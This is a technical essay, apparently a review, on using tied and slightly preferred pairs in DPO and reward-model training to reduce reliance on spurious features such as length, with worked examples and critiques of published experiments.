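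Ordinary pairs supply the direction that ties lack. If the ties are exact and data is unlimited, even a small share of ordinary pairs gives accuracy its full weight. With limited data, replacing ordinary pairs with ties leaves less evidence about which causal features matter and by how much. Adding ties to the existing pairs avoids that loss.

### Random and two-way labels

Random and two-way labels have the same average effect, but only two-way labels are guaranteed to balance exactly in a finite dataset. With random labels, the long answer will typically win between 45 and 55 of 100 ties. A 55-to-45 split corresponds to a target margin of 0.2, so the model would learn a slight preference for length. Among 10,000 ties, the long answer's share is typically within half a percentage point of 50%.

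A flexible model can also memorize random labels. If a tie appears in the data only once, with the long answer as the winner, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A large network trained repeatedly on this example can learn that this particular answer wins, even though a coin flip decided the label. It can do the same for other ties, with different winners, and push the loss on all of them close to zero. The ties then lose much of their effect, because the model can fit each label without giving up its general preference for length. Two-way labels prevent this, because the two copies of each tie contradict each other and their average loss cannot fall below 0.69.

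When training examples are limited, random labels have the advantage of covering more ties. A set of 10,000 examples can include 10,000 different ties with random labels, but only 5,000 with two-way labels. The extra variety may matter more than exact balance if the model sees each example only once and has little chance to memorize it. Moya and colleagues used random labels in their language-model experiment and trained for a single pass through the data.

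Labelling every tie in favour of the same side defeats the purpose of using ties. If a data team records ties as wins for the response that scores slightly higher on an automatic measure, any bias in that measure becomes a false preference. Moya and colleagues warn that labelling ties in a single direction "injects bias".

### Habits that the reference policy already has

DPO measures margins relative to the reference policy, so a margin of zero means that training has not changed the odds between the two responses. The model may still be more likely to produce one than the other.

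Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give a formula for the ideal DPO policy that makes this explicit:

π(A) / π(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Here p is the true probability that annotators prefer A to B. For a tie, p is 0.5, so the last factor is 1 for any β. If the reference policy is four times as likely to give the flattering answer as the plain one, the ideal DPO policy is too.

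Ties thus prevent DPO from adding to a spurious habit, but they do not remove an existing one. Theorem 6.2 has the same limit, since it concerns changes in the weights from the reference policy. It describes the model's total reliance on spurious features only if the reference policy does not rely on them at all. That is a strong assumption for a language model, because earlier training may have made it wordy or flattering.

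Chen and colleagues point out that keeping the reference policy's odds on tied pairs is a form of regularization. When they added near-ties to standard DPO for translation and summarization, the trained models stayed closer to the reference policy but performed worse. This is only indirect evidence about training on ties, because each near-tie still had a label naming one response as the winner.

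A reward model's margin doesn't depend on a reference policy, so ties pull the model towards giving both answers the same score. It can therefore learn to score answers without regard to flattery, whatever its initial weights.

That indifference does not fully carry over to a language model trained on its scores. RLHF penalizes drift from the reference model, so the best policy keeps the reference odds between two answers with equal rewards, and a four-to-one preference for one answer again stays four to one. In their reward-model experiments, Moya and colleagues avoid this effect by always selecting the item with the highest score, without using a reference policy. If a language model already flatters its users, ties can stop preference training from making the habit worse, but reversing it requires pairs in which the flattering answer loses.

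## What a slightly preferred pair teaches, compared with a tie

A developer who has collected close pairs can label them as ties, or have someone work out which response in each pair is better, perhaps by checking the facts, and label it the winner. The resulting slight preferences appear to offer everything that ties do, plus some information about quality. Whether they are better training data than ties depends on how else the winners and losers differ and how reliable the judging is.

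### A small gap with the usual target

The DPO loss does not account for the true gap between two responses, so a slight preference has the same target margin as a clear one (2 under the small-margin approximation). Chen and colleagues note that DPO treats every pair as having a clear winner.

Accuracy can supply only a little of the target margin for a slight pair. If its weight is 0.5, an accuracy gap of 2 adds 1 to the margin and a gap of 0.2 adds 0.1. A weight of 10 would give the slight pair its target margin of 2, but it would also give the clear pair a margin of 20. Training settles on a compromise that leaves slight pairs far below the target, so they keep pushing on the weights of all the other features that differ between winner and loser. The push on each weight is proportional to the difference in that feature. If the winner is more accurate by 0.2 and longer by 1, the push on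 the length weight is five times the push on the accuracy weight.

An experiment in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) shows how readily DPO picks up such differences. In one setting, a single pair of models generated the winners and losers, and in the other a varied pool of models did. The prompts and the underlying quality gap were the same, but the trained models' accuracy at ranking the pairs differed by about 27%. The paper attributes this to systematic signals besides quality in the data from a single pair of models, which DPO exploits without a matching improvement in the trained model's responses. The quality gap in this experiment was not necessarily small, but with a smaller gap, more of the margin DPO learns between winner and loser would have to come from such signals.

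*DCRM* (2025) proposes a score for preference pairs, based on the idea that a model should learn more from pairs whose winner and loser differ mainly in features it ought to learn, such as correctness, rather than in irrelevant ones, such as tone. By that standard, a slight preference with large differences in style is poor training data, and a tie is even worse. But the score rates each pair separately, so it doesn't capture the effect of irrelevant differences that point in opposite directions in different pairs.

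Take two slight preferences in which the winner is more accurate by 0.2. In one the winner is longer by 1, and in the other it is shorter by 1, like answer A in the sunlight pair. A model with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.5 on length gives them margins of 0.7 and −0.3. The exact loss produces these pushes, with β = 1:

| Training pair | Push on length | Push on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Slight preference, longer response wins | +0.33 | +0.07 |
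| Slight preference, shorter response wins | −0.57 | +0.11 |
| Both slight preferences together | −0.24 | +0.18 |
| A two-way tie with the same difference in length | −0.24 | 0 |

The two slight preferences lower the weight on length about as much as the tie does, because the pair that the model ranks wrongly changes that weight more than the other pair does. They also raise the weight on accuracy, which the tie does not change. This is the best case for slight preferences, and it occurs only when longer responses win half the time.

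The size of the gap matters here too. In their work on selecting ties, Moya and colleagues show that the net push from a two-way tie is proportional to tanh(b/2), where b is the margin that comes from spurious features. They leave open what happens when the two responses also differ in a causal feature. For a matched set of two preferences like the one above, the calculation is short. If accuracy contributes a to both margins, the net push is:

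sinh(b) / ( cosh(a) + cosh(b) )

This equals tanh(b/2) when a is 0. With b = 0.5, the push is 0.245 for a tie, 0.243 when accuracy contributes 0.2, and 0.107 when it contributes 2. Clear pairs correct the weight on length less because accuracy already gives them a large margin.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, is more critical of close pairs. It groups near-tied pairs with incoherent ones and argues that both produce gradients that pull the model in incompatible directions. This conflict does harm when the labels disagree about quality itself, but when they disagree about a spurious feature, it lowers the weight the model gives that feature.

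### Checked labels and noisy labels

The average margin that slight preferences teach a model depends on how often annotators choose the better response. Unbiased Bradley-Terry annotators split 55 to 45 when the gap between two responses is 0.2, so the average target margin is only 0.2, as it was for the sunlight pair. Their labels are nearly balanced without deliberate balancing. A large collection of slight preferences from unbiased but noisy annotators therefore trains a model in almost the same way as a collection of near-ties.

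If someone checks every pair and always labels the better response the winner, the average target rises to 2, which is ten times the true gap. If the better response tends to be longer, that tendency then affects the average difference in length ten times as much as before.

If each vote on a pair has a 55% chance of being right, a developer checking that pair would need about 270 independent votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Few close pairs can be settled by a quick, clear test, such as looking up the speed of light in a handbook.

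### The argument for preferring ties

In their July 2026 post on tie training, Elliott Thornley, Alex Semendinger and Christian Moya imagine a developer who inspects each supposed tie, decides which response is better and trains on that preference. They grant that this could help. If the labels are correct, the weights on causal features rise slightly, and if the winner scores higher on a spurious feature about half the time, the weight on that feature falls.

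Thornley and colleagues still favour ties. They argue that the weights on spurious features fall because the response with more of the spurious feature is preferred only half the time, which the balanced labels of ties guarantee. Slight preferences come close to this only when the gaps in quality are tiny, because the better response will usually have more of any feature that correlates with quality, even in close pairs. They therefore call slight preferences "strictly worse" in this respect, matching ties only in the limit of equal quality.

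Slight preferences lose the extra information that makes them attractive as a developer picks ever closer pairs to imitate ties. Each pair shifts the accuracy weight in proportion to its gap in accuracy, so the model learns about a tenth as much about accuracy from a pair with a gap of 0.02 as from a pair with a gap of 0.2.

They also point out that deciding between two nearly equal responses takes work, and that spurious features are most likely to sway this kind of judgment. If the winners are longer than the losers because the judge prefers longer responses, training on these pairs can make the model put more weight on length.

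The claims about the limit are correct as the gap approaches zero, but developers work with gaps that are small and nonzero. At a fixed gap, the comparison can favour either the slightly preferred pair or the tie.

### An example with two weights

Suppose responses differ in one causal feature, which measures their quality, and one spurious feature, on which the winner scores either 1 higher or 1 lower than the loser. Ordinary pairs are labelled correctly, and the winner's quality is higher by 2 in half of them and by 0.5 in the other half. In both halves, the winner has the higher spurious score 75% of the time. The target margin is 1 instead of 2, which halves every weight without changing any of the comparisons.

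Under the small-margin approximation, the weights solve two equations:

M_cc θ_c + M_cs θ_s = μ_c

M_cs θ_c + M_ss θ_s = μ_s

Here c and s denote the causal and spurious features. The vector μ holds the average feature differences between winner and loser, and M is the second-moment matrix of the feature differences across the whole training mixture, so M_cs is the average product of the causal and spurious differences.

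For ordinary pairs, μ_c is 1.25 and the spurious lean μ_s is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. M_cc is 2.125, M_cs is 0.625 and M_ss is 1. These values give a causal weight of 0.541 and a spurious weight of 0.162. Now suppose the developer replaces 30% of the ordinary pairs with close pairs. These are either exact ties or pairs with a gap of 0.2.

| Close pairs that make up 30% of the data | How often the response with the higher spurious score wins a close pair | Causal weight | Spurious weight |
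|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairs only) | – | 0.541 | 0.162 |
| Exact ties, random labels | 50% | 0.557 | 0.106 |
| Near-ties, random labels | 50% | 0.552 | 0.107 |
| Slight preferences, unbiased noisy labels | 50.2% | 0.556 | 0.106 |
| Slight preferences, correct labels | 52% | 0.594 | 0.101 |
| Slight preferences, correct labels, stronger lean | 60% | 0.579 | 0.150 |
| Slight preferences, correct labels, same lean as ordinary pairs | 75% | 0.547 | 0.244 |
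| Slight preferences from a biased judge | 65% | 0.526 | 0.208 |

The near-ties, the noisy labels, the 52% case and the biased judge all use the same close pairs, in which the better response has the higher spurious score 52% of the time. Random or noisy labels on these pairs work about as well as exact ties. Correct labels shrink the spurious weight slightly more than ties do (0.101 against 0.106) and do clearly better on the causal weight (0.594 against 0.557).

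The advantage disappears if the better response has the higher spurious score more often. When this happens in 60% of pairs, correct slight preferences still improve on ordinary pairs but remove much less of the spurious weight than ties do. At 75%, they increase the spurious weight by half, even though every label is correct.

### When correct labels beat random ones

A simple rule separates these cases. Solving the two equations for the spurious weight gives:

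θ_s = ( M_cc μ_s − M_cs μ_c ) / ( M_cc M_ss − M_cs² )

Changing the labels of the close pairs does not change M. Swapping winner and loser reverses the sign of both differences, so their squares and their product stay the same. Labels change only the averages μ_c and μ_s.

With random labels, close pairs contribute nothing to either average. With correct labels, they add q × g to μ_c and q × ℓ to μ_s, where q is their share of the data, g is their average gap and ℓ is their spurious lean. The spurious weight therefore changes by:

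q ( M_cc ℓ − M_cs g ) / ( M_cc M_ss − M_cs² )

The denominator is positive, so correct labels give the lower spurious weight when:

ℓ / g < M_cs / M_cc

The left side is the spurious lean per unit of gap among the close pairs. The right side is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin for predicting the spurious difference from the causal difference across the whole mixture. Correct labels help if the close pairs' spurious lean is smaller than this line predicts for their gap.

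In the 52% case, the lean is 0.04 and the gap is 0.2, so the left side is 0.04 / 0.2, or 0.20. The right side is larger, at 0.4399 / 1.4995, or 0.29, so correct labels do better. With a gap of 0.2, the two sides are equal when the better response has the higher spurious score 52.9% of the time.

Thornley and colleagues are right that correct slight preferences usually add to the spurious lean, which random labels never do on average. But correct labels also raise μ_c, the average causal advantage of the winners, and the phrase "strictly worse" leaves out the effect of this increase. Under the rule, when causal and spurious differences are correlated, raising μ_c lowers the spurious weight, because the causal feature can account for more of the margin. If M_cs is zero, this second effect disappears and any positive lean makes slight preferences worse, as they say.

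The gap does not have to be tiny either, as long as the lean shrinks in proportion to it. With the lean held at 0.2 per unit of gap, as in the 52% case, correct slight preferences give a spurious weight of 0.103 at a gap of 0.1 and 0.096 at a gap of 0.5, while exact ties stay at 0.106. The two methods converge as the gap goes to zero, with slight preferences giving the lower, and therefore better, spurious weight until then.

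Close pairs may lean more than this. The lean should shrink with the gap, since neither of two equally good responses is the better one, but it may shrink slowly. If it falls in a straight line from its value at a gap of 0.5 in the ordinary pairs to zero at no gap, the better response has the higher spurious score 60% of the time at a gap of 0.2. The lean per unit of gap is then 1, far above the break-even level, and ties work better than slight preferences at every gap below 0.5. The 52% case therefore applies to a developer whose close pairs come from a source with a much weaker correlation than the ordinary data, or who selects close pairs to weaken the correlation.

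Also, lowering the spurious weight helps only while the weight is positive. If unbiased Bradley-Terry annotators label the ordinary pairs and training runs to convergence, the weight is already zero. Exact ties keep it at zero, but correct slight preferences that satisfy the rule push it below zero, so the model learns to penalize the spurious feature.

Small datasets add a risk that the rule leaves out. Among 100 slight preferences with an expected rate of 52%, the actual rate will typically fall between 47% and 57%, which extends well past the break-even point. Two-way labels avoid this problem.

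All of these weights rest on the small-margin approximation, which gives each pair a fixed target that the exact loss doesn't have. In this example, a positive causal weight is enough to rank every ordinary pair and every correct slight preference properly, so unlimited training would keep raising that weight forever. The closest pairs alone would determine the final spurious weight. With β = 1, it would settle at 0.55 for ordinary pairs, 0.04 for the 52% case and 0 for exact ties. Ties would then do better after all, although a spurious weight of 0.04 would hardly matter beside a very large causal weight. Short training runs stay closer to the approximation, but the difference between 0.101 and 0.106 is too small to decide a developer's choice.

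The example also leaves out the absolute quality of the responses, since the loss depends only on differences between them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) separately varied the winner's quality and the gap between winner and loser, using datasets derived from the public UltraFeedback dataset, and found that the winner's quality mattered more. A linear model with fixed features cannot reproduce that result.

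### How biased judging backfires

The biased judge in the example picks the better response 55% of the time, as unbiased noisy annotators would, but unlike them it picks the response with the higher spurious score 65% of the time. The resulting spurious weight is 0.208, almost twice what random labels give on the same pairs. Ordinary pairs alone give 0.162, so the developer would have done better to leave the close pairs out.

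The same rule applies when the judge is imperfect, but g and ℓ are now measured from the labelled winner to the loser. If the judge is right 55% of the time, the average gap falls from 0.2 to 0.02, so the permitted lean also falls to a tenth of its previous value.

| How often the judge picks the better response | Highest rate of picking the higher spurious score at which the labels still beat random ones |
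|---|---|
| 100% | 52.9% |
| 80% | 51.8% |
| 55% | 50.3% |

At 55% accuracy, almost any bias makes the judge's labels worse than coin flips. The labels become worse than having no close pairs once the judge picks the response with the higher spurious score about 58% of the time. Real judges can exceed that level. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges chose the longer response in 68.7% of the cases where human annotators saw a tie and the judge did not. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of AI models that evaluate speech, found that a bias towards longer responses mainly affects examples close in quality.

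More votes do not solve this problem if the judges share the bias, because voting removes only random error. In the example, the judge's two rates imply that when the better response has the lower spurious score, the judge picks it only about 40% of the time. A majority of many such judges would almost always choose the response with the higher spurious score, even when that response was worse. Training on those majority labels would give a spurious weight of 0.451, about equal to the causal weight of 0.453.

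A correction that suits random labelling errors can fail when the errors follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, after flipping some labels either at random or so that shorter responses won more often. When they flipped at least 20% of the labels according to length, Dr.DPO, a method designed to allow for label noise, performed worse than ordinary DPO.

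Biased judging can also damage tie training. A judge who likes long answers may declare a tie when the longer response is actually worse. Random labels still keep the judge's preference out of μ, but these false ties weaken the correlation between the causal and spurious differences in M. In the two-weight example, if the response with the higher spurious score is worse by 0.2 in every supposed tie, the spurious weight is 0.143. This is worse than the 0.106 from exact ties, but still better than ordinary pairs alone and much better than the 0.208 from the biased judge's slight preferences.

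### Pairs aimed at a known feature

A developer who knows which spurious feature is causing trouble can also collect or construct pairs in which the better response scores lower on that feature, and label them correctly. Thornley and colleagues call this aimed-preference training. The sunlight example is one such pair, since its more accurate answer is also shorter and less flattering.

An aimed pair always pushes the spurious weight down, whereas half of the labels on ties push it up. When the spurious feature contributes 0.2 to the margin between the two responses, an aimed pair with a negligible gap pushes the weight down with a strength of 0.55, and a tie with a random label pushes it down with an average strength of 0.05. When the feature contributes 2, the strengths are 0.88 for the aimed pair and 0.38 for the tie.

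Thornley and colleagues note that aimed pairs have the largest advantage over ties when the spurious weight is small and the problem is mild, and that ties nearly match them when the weight is large. The near match holds if the two copies of a two-way tie count as one example, since their combined push at a contribution of 2 is 0.76. If each copy counts separately, a tie never reaches half the strength of an aimed pair.

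They also object that training on aimed pairs has no natural stopping point, because the loss keeps falling after the spurious weight reaches zero. In the two-weight example, replacing about 12% of the ordinary pairs with aimed pairs of gap 0.2 brings the spurious weight to zero and raises the causal weight to 0.600. Replacing 30% gives a spurious weight of −0.205, so the model penalizes the feature more strongly than the original model rewarded it. The developer has to measure the spurious weight or test for it to find the right share, which changes with the data. With a single spurious feature, exact ties move the weight towards zero without crossing it.

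A gentler version selects correct slight preferences so that the winner has the higher spurious score exactly half the time. In the example, 30% of such pairs give a causal weight of 0.598 and a spurious weight of 0.088, both better than with exact ties. This combines the balance of ties with the information in correct labels, but only for features the developer can measure.

Aimed pairs have the same limitation, which is the first objection Thornley and colleagues raise against them. A developer can aim pairs at response length and still leave the winners more flattering than the losers, or create a new bias if the short winners also tend to be blunt. Ties avoid this problem because developers can balance their labels without naming or measuring any feature.

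## Experiments that add ties to preference training

The argument for ties has so far relied on calculations with a few fixed features. Moya and colleagues tested it in linear models, then in a small neural network and a language model that recommends hotels. They built the data for every experiment, so they knew which features were spurious and could reverse the correlation at test time.

### Linear models

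Linear models satisfy the theory's main assumptions, so these runs mostly test whether its derivation is correct. Each response had five causal and five spurious features, and the spurious features varied five times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs. The researchers trained on 8,000 examples, raised the share of ties from zero to 50%, and repeated each run with 30 random seeds. As the formula predicts, the spurious weights shrank to about a third of their no-ties size with 30% ties and about a sixth with 50%.

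A second run used near-ties, with a variance of 0.1 on each causal feature and 5 on each spurious one. These pairs were not especially close, since their typical causal difference was about a third of that in ordinary pairs, but a coin flip still decided the winner. The spurious weights fell sharply, as predicted, and the overall size of the causal weights changed much less.

Moya and colleagues also trained a simple reward model on comparisons among five items, with ties making up a quarter of the data. Without ties, the weight on the spurious feature stayed away from zero however many comparisons they added. Choosing the item with the highest learned score then gave worse results when the spurious correlation disappeared or reversed. Including ties moved the weight towards zero and reduced this decline in performance.

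### A neural network with hidden features

A neural network has no separate weights for causal and spurious features. To test whether ties still help in that case, the researchers gave each response a hidden quality score and derived its features from that score. Ten features were noisy causal measurements, and the rest were spurious, including one very strong shortcut. A fixed random network mixed all the features together, and a second network had to learn preferences from the result.

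After training on ordinary pairs alone, this network picked the better response only about 25% of the time on the reversed test. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was mostly following the spurious features. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs made no difference. With 25% ties, accuracy on the reversed test rose to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs, and accuracy under the training conditions held steady. Ties had little visible effect in small training sets.

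More data did not help, partly because the shortcut predicted the labels better than the causal features could. Read plainly, the settings imply that the ten causal features together determine quality, which has a standard deviation of 1, to within about 0.32, while the shortcut alone determines it to within about 0.025. Length had the same advantage in the earlier example of a model with only a noisy measure of accuracy. Additional pairs from the same source only confirm that the shortcut works.

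Moya and colleagues also compared accuracy on pairs where the spurious features agree with quality and pairs where they oppose it. With 25% ties, the difference fell from about 70 percentage points to 45, and accuracy on a reversed test also improved. But a 45-point difference means accuracy on the opposing pairs was at most 55%, which is hard to reconcile with 70% on the reversed test, since that test should consist mostly of such pairs. The two measures may come from different runs or test pairs.

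The paper is also unclear about how close the ties in this experiment were. Its description of the method refers to near-ties, but its table of settings describes exact ties, made by flipping the sign of every spurious feature and leaving the causal ones unchanged. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that near-ties are good enough.

### Hotel recommendations

For the language-model test, Moya and colleagues wrote a program that generates descriptions of hotels. A hotel's true value depends on its price, distance, star rating and, depending on the user, its amenities. Seven other details, such as street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees, don't affect its value, but in the training data they had a correlation of 0.99 with it. Each prompt describes two hotels and asks which is the better choice. The labels on ordinary pairs always named the more valuable hotel.

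The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with about a billion parameters. They made one pass through 5,000 ordinary pairs and adjusted only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA). They then tested the model on 2,000 pairs with the usual correlation, 2,000 with the correlation removed and 2,000 with it reversed.

Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal value, and a coin flip decided the label. In a high-contrast tie, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most attractive setting for every spurious detail, and the other had the least attractive. In a low-contrast tie, the spurious details followed each hotel's value, as in the ordinary data, so the two hotels also looked alike.

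| Training data | Usual correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| 30% ties, all high-contrast | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| 30% ties, a quarter high-contrast | 89.40% | 83.40% | 83.20% |
| 30% ties, a tenth high-contrast | 90.75% | 84.10% | 81.70% |
| 30% ties, all low-contrast | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |

After ordinary training, the model scored 28 points lower when the correlation was reversed. With high-contrast ties, it scored 6 points lower, and accuracy on the usual test did not fall.

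The improvement was smaller when the correlation was absent. The model trained on high-contrast ties scored 83% without the correlation and 92% with it. If the tests are otherwise equally hard, this gap means that the spurious details still affected its choices. The models trained on the four sets of ties all scored between 82% and 84% without the correlation, so contrast made a clear difference only when the correlation was reversed.

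The same model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. Training on ties may have overcorrected, teaching the model to penalize attractive details. But a small remaining preference for those details could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gives a weight of 1 to value and 0.3 to the spurious details. If the details run exactly opposite to value, they shrink every margin by 30%, but the model still prefers the better hotel. If they vary independently of value, they can make the model choose the worse of two hotels with similar value.

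The scores in the table appear to come from single training runs, although the settings list five seeds. Every score is a whole number of correct answers out of 2,000, which would be unlikely if the scores were averages over five runs. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little. The 74% figure is also slightly wrong, because the paper reports 74.5% accuracy when the first hotel is better and 77.8% when the second is better, and an overall score cannot be lower than both.

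These separate scores offer a rough check on the claim that ties reduce reliance on features nobody has named. One answer in every pair names the first hotel and the other names the second, and coin-flip labels favour neither position. On the usual test, accuracy was higher when the second hotel was better, by 5 points after ordinary training and 9 points with high-contrast ties. On the reversed test, the difference was 17 points after ordinary training and 12 with high-contrast ties. These results come from single runs, so they cannot establish whether ties weakened the model's preference for one position.

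### How many ties

In a separate set of runs, the researchers varied the share of ties from zero to 50% and averaged the results over five seeds. Accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% to 86.4%. Raising the share from zero to 10%, which meant adding about 556 ties to 5,000 ordinary pairs, accounted for 11.4 of those 22.3 points. The formula for the linear case also predicts diminishing returns. Results also varied less between runs as the share of ties rose, with the standard deviation falling from 2.9 points to 0.9.

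Moya and colleagues report two different mixing ratios for the main experiment. The main text gives α, the share of ordinary pairs, as 0.3, which would mean 70% ties. The appendix gives α = 0.7 in its settings and 1 − α = 0.3 beside its results, which would mean 30% ties. The researchers' post on tie training also gives 30% ties, so the two shares seem to be swapped in the main text.

### Better data or just more of it

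The models trained on ties also saw more data, about 2,140 ties on top of the full set of 5,000 ordinary pairs, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* responds that more ordinary data did not help the neural network, as its theorem predicts, and that high-contrast ties beat low-contrast ones (87% against 77% on the reversed test) with the same amount of training data.

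The comparison between types of tie is the better argument because it holds the model and the task fixed, but the difference between them accounts for only 10 of the 23 points gained on the reversed test. Low-contrast ties alone produced the other 13, along with most of the gain on the test without the correlation. The theory predicts little benefit from these ties, because their hotels barely differ in the spurious details. Moya and colleagues suggest that the ties' random labels and small differences in value acted as a weak general regularizer. Longer training could also have contributed; the neural network's plateau doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a different model and task. Training another copy of Llama on about 7,140 ordinary pairs would help separate these explanations.

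Hotel descriptions generated from a template are also much simpler than real preference data. All seven spurious details varied together and tracked value almost perfectly, and the researchers knew in advance which details to vary. In later work on selecting ties, Moya and colleagues found that ties also helped a model with 4 billion parameters and worked on real safety data with emojis inserted as the spurious feature. The size of the problem depends heavily on how researchers build the task, since the same Llama model scored 30.5% on the reversed test after ordinary training in the later version of the hotel task, compared with 64% in the earlier version.

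### The missing comparison with slight preferences

None of these experiments labels the near-ties with their true winners. This would be easy in the hotel task, because the program computes every hotel's value. Replacing each coin flip with the correct answer would turn the same pairs into slight preferences. Without such an experiment, the claim that ties work better than slight preferences rests on theory, and the two-weight example showed that whether this is true depends on the data.

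The result would depend largely on which near-ties were used. In the high-contrast ties, it is random which hotel looks better, so the more valuable hotel looks better about half the time. These are the best conditions for slight preferences, and under the small-margin approximation, correct labels should do at least as well as coin flips. In the low-contrast ties, the more valuable hotel tends to look slightly better. With correct labels, those pairs would only add more ordinary data with small gaps.

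The closest existing evidence comes from machine translation. Chen and colleagues had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They paired the best translation with the worst to form a clear preference, and paired the two different translations with the closest scores to form a near-tie. For Chinese to English, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. The near-ties made ordinary DPO perform worse when the higher-scoring translation counted as the winner. Performance did not fall when the researchers labelled the same pairs as ties and used two loss functions that allow ties.

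They also measured margins on pairs that the models had not seen in training. These are the results for β = 0.1:

| Treatment of near-ties in training | Average margin on clear pairs | Standard deviation of margins on near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Labelled with the higher-scoring translation as winner | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Marked as ties, Rao-Kupper loss | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Marked as ties, Davidson loss | 4.6 | 2.0 |

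A model trained only on clear pairs gave many near-ties very large margins in one direction or the other. Adding near-ties with a labelled winner shrank the margins on both clear pairs and near-ties by roughly two thirds. It also raised the accuracy of a rule that classified pairs as clear or tied by the size of their margin, from 60% to 67%. Labelling the near-ties as ties instead shrank their margins much more than those on clear pairs, and with the Rao-Kupper loss the same rule was 73% accurate.

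This favours tie labels over slight preferences, but the loss function and the labels both changed, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered. Adding a tie outcome to the loss also differs from tie training, which uses balanced labels. BLEURT makes errors too, and a tiny difference in its scores may not identify the better translation. Chen and colleagues did not measure reliance on spurious features.

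No later study appears to have made the direct comparison by early December 2026. The work on selecting ties compares ways of choosing exact ties, and its hotel task excludes ordinary pairs with a small difference in value. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning simulators of game environments from preferences, compared training on exact ties with discarding them and found small, inconsistent differences. In the puzzle game Sokoban, training on ties lowered the error of a standard method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085.

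### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test could use the hotel program to generate one pool of close pairs and change only their labels. One model would train on coin-flip labels, another on two-way labels, a third on the true winners and a fourth on labels from a simulated version of the biased judge in the two-weight example. A fifth would train on the same number of extra ordinary pairs instead of the close pairs, to measure the effect of more data. All five would start from the same model, train on the same 5,000 ordinary pairs and take the same number of training steps.

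The researchers would need to repeat this with different gaps in value and different correlations between value and appearance. Correct labels should lose their advantage over coin flips as the share of pairs where the better hotel also looks better rises from 50% to 60% and then 75%. The break-even share may differ from the 52.9% in the two-weight example. If coin flips did better even at 50%, the approximation would be missing something important about language models.

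A model that had learned to dislike attractive details would also do well on the reversed test. In their work on selecting ties, Moya and colleagues therefore add a test in which the spurious details carry no information, so that a bias in either direction lowers accuracy. They use the same hotels in every test and change only the spurious details. They also swap those details within a single hotel's description and measure how much the model's score changes. A test on hotels of similar value would be a useful addition, since correct labels might teach the model to recognize small differences that coin-flip labels teach it to ignore.

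The experiment would need more runs than the original. If results varied between runs by 0.9 points, as they did with 50% ties, each version would need about 13 runs to detect a one-point difference reliably. If they varied by 2.9 points, as they did in ordinary training, each version would need more than 100.

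## Slight preferences in practice: smaller margins, lower weights and discarding

Although the direct comparison has not been done, developers must decide what to do with the many pairs that annotators mark "slightly better". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to record only which response won, so training treats a slight preference like any other. Some teams instead use the reported strength to change the loss, and others discard the slight pairs.

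The examples below code "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3.

### A required margin that grows with strength

For the reward models behind its Llama 2 chat models, Meta subtracted a number from the margin before computing the loss, as described in *Llama 2* (2023):

loss = −log σ( margin − m )

The number m is a required margin that grows with reported strength. It makes every pair, including the slight ones, push harder than under the plain loss, so slight pairs lose influence only relative to clear ones. When the model's margin is 0, a slight pair with m = 1 pushes with a strength of 0.73 instead of 0.50, and a "much better" pair with m = 3 pushes with 0.95. Under the small-margin approximation, now taken around m, the target margin rises from 2 to 2 + m.

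Meta tested two sizes of required margin on its own helpfulness data and reported accuracy separately for each preference strength. The margin helped on pairs with a clear winner, and the larger one helped more. The larger margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, which gives the language model more room to drift from the reference policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

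*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated each pair's preference strength and used it to set the required margin. Adding the margin helped only slightly when the training data contained only strong preferences, and more clearly when it contained all the preferences. This makes sense, since a margin carries information about strength only if strengths differ. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) instead sets the margin from the reward model's confidence, and warns against penalizing subtle differences in quality too heavily.

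### Scaling the loss by strength

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

loss = −m log σ( margin )

This has the same effect as repeating each "much better" pair three times. The gradient from each of those pairs is three times as large as under the plain loss, while the gradient from a slight pair is unchanged. The target margin stays at 2 for both.

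The plain loss can let close pairs dominate training. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example in which the model assigns the correct order a probability of about 50% in a pair with a wide gap and 8% in a pair with a negligible gap. The plain loss then pushes with a strength of 0.50 on the first pair and 0.92 on the second. The paper therefore weights each pair by a function of its gap.

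That remedy has a drawback when the model's error comes from a spurious feature. Misranked close pairs, such as the sunlight pair for a model that favours length, help correct the error, but scaling by strength reduces their share of the total.

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. They trained each version twice, once from an ordinary chat model and once from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings.

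| Loss | RewardBench, from the chat model | Good against great responses, from the chat model | RewardBench, from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 |
| Required margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.7 |

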